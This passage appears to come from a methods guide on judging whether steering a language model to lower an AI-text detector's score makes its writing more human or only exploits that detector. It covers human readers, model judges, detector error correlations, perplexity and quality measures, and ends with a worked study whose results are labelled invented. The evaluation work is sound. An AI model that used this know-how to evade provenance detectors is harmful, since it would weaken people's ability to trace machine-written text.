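| The same detector's score improves on new texts | The intervention reliably changes this detector's score | Whether the writing is more human or better |
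| A related detector's score also improves | The change isn't peculiar to one detector | How much of it is shared error |
| The provider's detector catches more of its model's new texts at a fixed false-positive rate | The provider can trace the model better in conditions like the test's | Whether it can rule out other models trained on the same detector |

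## What evidence can judge the result instead?

A good judge must measure the property the developer wants, and its errors must be unrelated to those of the detector that supplied the signal. The choice also depends on whether the developer wants text that seems human or text that is good.

### Human readers

Most people can't tell whether a person wrote a text, but some are very good at it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) took 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had a language model write a counterpart to each, with the same title, subtitle and target length. Readers labelled all 60 in random order, without knowing that the articles came in pairs. The team did this five times, using new articles each time, for a total of 300.

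Four readers who never used language models for writing flagged 56.7% of the machine-written articles in the first batch as machine-written, along with about 52% of the human ones. They did little better than chance, yet rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5. Five readers who often used language models for writing flagged 92.7% of the machine-written articles and 3% to 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, although nobody had trained them or told them about their mistakes.

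The team looked for such readers because one person had done almost perfectly on the first batch, so results from that batch could overstate such readers' accuracy. The later batches don't have this problem, and the majority vote on them was right for 239 of 240 articles.

Individual readers were less reliable. One of the five caught only 16.7% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, because this reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. A steering vector that only added contractions might have fooled this reader completely. The others relied on different cues, so a panel of several readers is much safer than one. Across all explanations, 53.1% mentioned vocabulary, 35.9% sentence structure, 24.8% grammar or punctuation, and 23.7% originality.

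If untrained readers see no difference between two versions of a model, that is hardly evidence of anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. A model may have little room to seem more human to such readers. Experienced readers need more testing too, since Russell and colleagues tested them only on American non-fiction and models from 2024.

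### Language models as judges

Language models used to be poor at this task. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, had 15 models judge 1,000 human texts and 1,000 texts by each of the 15. Average accuracy was 52.0% for the oldest models, from 2023 and early 2024, and 93.7% for those from 2026. The oldest models called almost everything human. The generation after them flagged too many human texts, and most of the newest rarely made either mistake. (The human texts came from a public collection, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.)

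Yuan and colleagues found no consistent pattern in how well models detect their own text. Some models were slightly better at it and others slightly worse. This matters when a developer uses a model to judge a steered copy of itself, because a model that recognises its own writing might be an odd judge.

Desai and colleagues tested the best models on 1,000 news articles published after the models' release. The models' verdicts agreed with Pangram's on 93% to 98% of the articles. This is some evidence against memorisation, but because Pangram was the reference, the test can't reveal errors that the models share with it.

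The same study finds that accuracy depends on exposure, meaning how much of a writer's text a model saw in training. The evidence is strong for naming human authors. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, named the user behind 2% of Reddit comments by people who had been inactive in that forum for a year, and 69% by people with more than 500 posts there. It also named the right lab for nearly all texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but for only 35% of texts from eight other labs. Desai and colleagues call exposure only a likely factor in telling human from machine text. They found that accuracy on that task rises with a model's general capability, with a correlation of 0.94 across 61 models.

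If exposure does affect human-or-machine verdicts, those verdicts are harder to interpret for a newly steered model, which may write in a style no judge has seen before. If judges call more of its text human, the text may be more like human writing or merely unfamiliar.

A language model can also explain its verdict, but the explanation may be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts. When it used this argument on texts with human ideas and machine-written prose, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. However, changing every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents altered at most four verdicts of each kind for three leading models, no more than rerunning the same prompt did. The dates probably decided few verdicts, but choosing test texts without dates has no downside.

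### A second detector

If a trained detector supplied the signal, a zero-shot detector is the obvious second opinion, and the reverse. The two should also have different developers and training texts, but even then their errors may overlap. A developer can measure this on machine texts of known provenance. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares that the two detectors miss, and m₁₂ the share that both miss. The correlation between their misses is

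r = (m₁₂ − m₁m₂) / √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both detectors miss exactly the same texts.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* gives figures that show how much two detectors' misses can overlap. On the RAID benchmark, Open Pangram missed 28% of the machine texts. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram missed and 4% of the rest, or 13% overall. The two detectors therefore missed the same 10.1% of machine texts, compared with 3.6% if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses (r) is 0.43. For Open Pangram and Binoculars, which differ in type and training, r was 0.27. That is better but still well above zero, presumably because some machine texts are hard for any detector.

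Errors on human text can follow a different pattern. Among 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged 5,278, very close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from those years, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram flagged. Pangram 4 was therefore an excellent check on Open Pangram's false positives but a much poorer check on its misses. A developer has to measure how much detectors' errors overlap separately for human and machine text.

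These correlations are between verdicts, but for a developer who ranks or steers one model's outputs, the correlation between the two detectors' scores on that model's texts matters more. Human texts don't belong in this calculation because any two good detectors score them lower than machine texts, and that difference alone would produce a high correlation. A high correlation within one model's texts means that the second detector adds little new evidence. It doesn't prove that the detectors share an error, since both may be responding to the style the developer wants to change.

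Texts that predate ChatGPT are an easy source of writing known to be human. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used old applications to confirm that GPTZero and Pangram rarely label human essays "AI". GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts. They couldn't measure how often the detectors missed AI-written essays, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. A developer can avoid this problem by generating as much machine text as the test requires.

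The test texts must also be new to the detector. Open Pangram was trained on part of a collection called EditLens. When *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* left out results on the rest of that collection, its estimate of the share of fully machine-written English text that Open Pangram detects fell from 89.9% to 72.5%.

### Measures that need no detector

Perplexity on held-out human text is more informative than it may seem. A model's average log-perplexity on human text is

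H + D

where H is the unpredictability of human writing itself and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human writing and the model's predictions. H is the same for every model, so a lower perplexity means that the model's probabilities have moved closer to human writing. To test a steering vector, the developer adds it while the model processes human texts and computes the perplexity again. A detector mustn't choose these texts, or the measure will inherit its preferences.

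Some failures barely change perplexity, though, so someone also has to look at what the model writes. Suppose a model starts to write nonsense in one text out of ten and otherwise stays the same. The probability it gives to any human text falls by 10%, which raises −log(probability) by 0.105 for the whole text. Over 500 tokens, that is 0.0002 per token, and a perplexity of 20 becomes 20.004.

MAUVE and similar measures compare a model's outputs with human texts. They should detect nonsense in the outputs, but also any other difference between the two sets, such as topic, length or spelling. The outputs and the human texts should therefore answer the same prompts at similar lengths, and both samples should be large, because small samples give noisy results.

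Simple counts of vocabulary can catch gross damage. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) compares the lexical diversity of generated text with the range found in human text. Outputs above that range contained nonsense and grammatical errors, while those below it were repetitive. More diversity therefore improves text only up to a point. Text within the human range was fluent, according to the study, but fluent text can still be easy to recognise as machine-written.

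Task scores, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly, measure whether the model can still perform its tasks, but not whether its writing seems human.

### Is the writing any good?

A developer who wants good writing should measure quality directly, because detector scores are a poor substitute. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, tested this on 4,729 pairs of texts for which people had chosen the better one. They counted Pangram as correct if it scored that text as more human. They also trained their own quality models, and the table shows the best of these:

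| Pairs of texts | Pangram | Quality model |
|---|---|---|
| Human against machine | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Stories by people and machines | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| Machine drafts and edited versions | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Human against human | 47.3% | 67.3% |
| Chatbot answers, judged by the public | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Average | 65.0% | 74.3% |

Pangram performed close to chance when both texts had the same provenance, as they do when a developer ranks several outputs of one model.

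The quality models were trained on 1,000 paragraphs written by language models and then edited by expert writers. Each had a score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The best model, based on ModernBERT, learned both to pick the edited version and to predict the scores.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested whether selecting by this score improves writing. They generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 machine drafts and dropped any that scored lower than the draft. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random remaining version and the top-scoring version. The average ranks were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random version and 1.58 for the top-scoring one, where 1 is best. Because the random version was edited too, the top-scoring version's advantage over it must come from selecting by score. The writers agreed with the quality model in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% when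 the scores were more than a point apart.

Selection by detector score needs this kind of test, in which people compare the selected text with a randomly chosen one. But the quality model isn't a fully independent judge of detector-based training. The worse text in every training pair was a machine's unedited draft, so the model may partly have learned to detect machine writing. A later version also learned from 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, all scored 10 because of who wrote them. The original model's 67.3% on pairs of human texts shows that it learned more than whether a person or a machine wrote a text, but a developer should still measure how strongly its scores correlate with the detector's.

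Another approach is to count faults. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", the popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. The researchers derived seven kinds of fault from the answers: low information density, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, poor structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and answers to search queries, decided whether each text was slop, and marked the faulty passages.

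The editors barely agreed on the overall verdict. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors, though agreement was better on news alone. They agreed more on where the faults were. In the articles, 64% to 80% of marked passages overlapped a passage marked by another editor. Texts with more marked passages were more likely to count as slop (correlation 0.63). Asking readers to mark faults therefore seems more reliable than asking them for a yes-or-no verdict.

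Neither standard text metrics nor language models reproduced the editors' slop verdicts well. When Shaib and colleagues tried to predict the verdicts from text metrics, including repetition and readability, the best AUROC was 0.64 with one method and 0.68 with another, both using only features of sentence structure. Three language models (GPT-5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3), given the editors' full guide, called 3% to 8% of the texts slop, compared with about 35% for the editors. Their agreement with the editors was close to chance (kappa between −0.01 and 0.03).

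The kappa is this low partly because the editors disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can agree with them. The marked passages are better evidence against the models. When GPT-5 looked for one kind of fault at a time, it marked something in 80% of the news articles, close to the editors' 82%, but its marks covered only about 3% of the characters the editors had marked. Newer models may do better, given how quickly language models improved at judging provenance.

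### One study from question to verdict

Suppose a developer has built a steering direction d from detector A's scores and wants to know whether subtracting it makes a model's answers seem more human, apart from any change in length. The study could go like this:

1. Collect 2,000 questions with human answers from before ChatGPT, and have the model answer the same questions. Give all the answers the same spacing and spelling, and cut them to 150 words.
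2. Split the questions into 1,400 for building directions, 400 for tuning and 200 for the final test. Both answers to a question stay in the same part.
3. Build d from detector A's scores and u from the true labels. Add 19 random directions, and scale all of them to the same length.
4. Choose a layer and strength for each direction on the tuning questions, with the same search for all of them. Write down what would count as success, and change nothing after that.
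5. Choose detector B, and measure how its errors correlate with A's on the tuning texts.
6. Have the model answer the test questions with and without steering. As a length-only baseline, have the unsteered model also write answers with the same word counts as the steered ones.
7. Show five readers each steered answer beside the unsteered answer of the same length, in random order and without labels. Ask which one a person more likely wrote. Ask a second group which answer is better.

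The developer should first test the readers on texts from the tuning set whose origin is known, and keep only those who do clearly better than chance. If the readers' majority vote truly favours the steered answer in 60% of pairs, 200 pairs give about an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. If the true share is 55%, the same chance requires almost 800 pairs. At the $2 per text that Russell and colleagues paid, having five readers judge 200 pairs, or 400 texts, would cost $4,000.

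Here is an invented set of results. Lower scores count as more human.

| Answers | Detector A | Detector B | Readers choosing the steered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |
| Unsteered, same length as steered | 0.84 | 0.87 | – |
| Random direction with the lowest A score | 0.81 | 0.86 | – |
| Steered with d | 0.50 | 0.85 | 104 of 200 |
| Steered with u | 0.62 | 0.70 | 124 of 200 |

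Subtracting d lowers detector A's score by 0.40, and length explains only 0.06 of that drop. None of the random directions lowers the score nearly as much. Judged by these results alone, subtracting d would look clearly successful.

But detector B's score hardly changes, and readers choose the answer steered with d only 52% of the time (95% confidence interval 45% to 59%). They choose answers steered with u 62% of the time (55% to 69%), so readers can notice a more human style, and steering can produce one in this model. Without the result for u, the developer couldn't rule out insensitive readers or a badly chosen layer. With it, the developer can conclude that d mostly exploits detector A's biases. A small improvement is still possible, but readers are unlikely to prefer d's answers as often as 60% of the time.

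Other patterns would lead to different verdicts:

| Detector A | Detector B | Readers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves no more than with random directions | Any result | No change | Any disturbance of the model lowers A's score |
| Improves no more than in the length-only baseline | Any result | No change | The direction mainly changes length |
| Improves | Improves | No change | The detectors share an error, or readers overlook a real change |
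| Improves | No change | More human | The change is real, but B doesn't respond to it |
| Improves | Improves | More human, but worse | The style is more human at the expense of quality |
| No change | No change | More human | Possibly luck, so the developer should repeat the test |

The results are hardest to interpret when both detectors' scores improve but readers see no change. Perplexity on held-out human text can help explain them. If perplexity falls when the developer subtracts d, but not when they subtract random directions, the model has moved closer to human writing in ways that readers don't notice. If perplexity rises, an error shared by both detectors becomes the more likely explanation.

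The same design works for score weighting, with trained models in place of directions. One model trains on texts drawn by detector weight, one on the texts with human labels, and one on texts drawn after the detector weights have been shuffled among the texts. All three get the same number of draws. Shuffling keeps the pattern of repetition, so repetition can't explain a gain over the shuffled model. It may still explain Drayson and colleagues' win over the Oracle.
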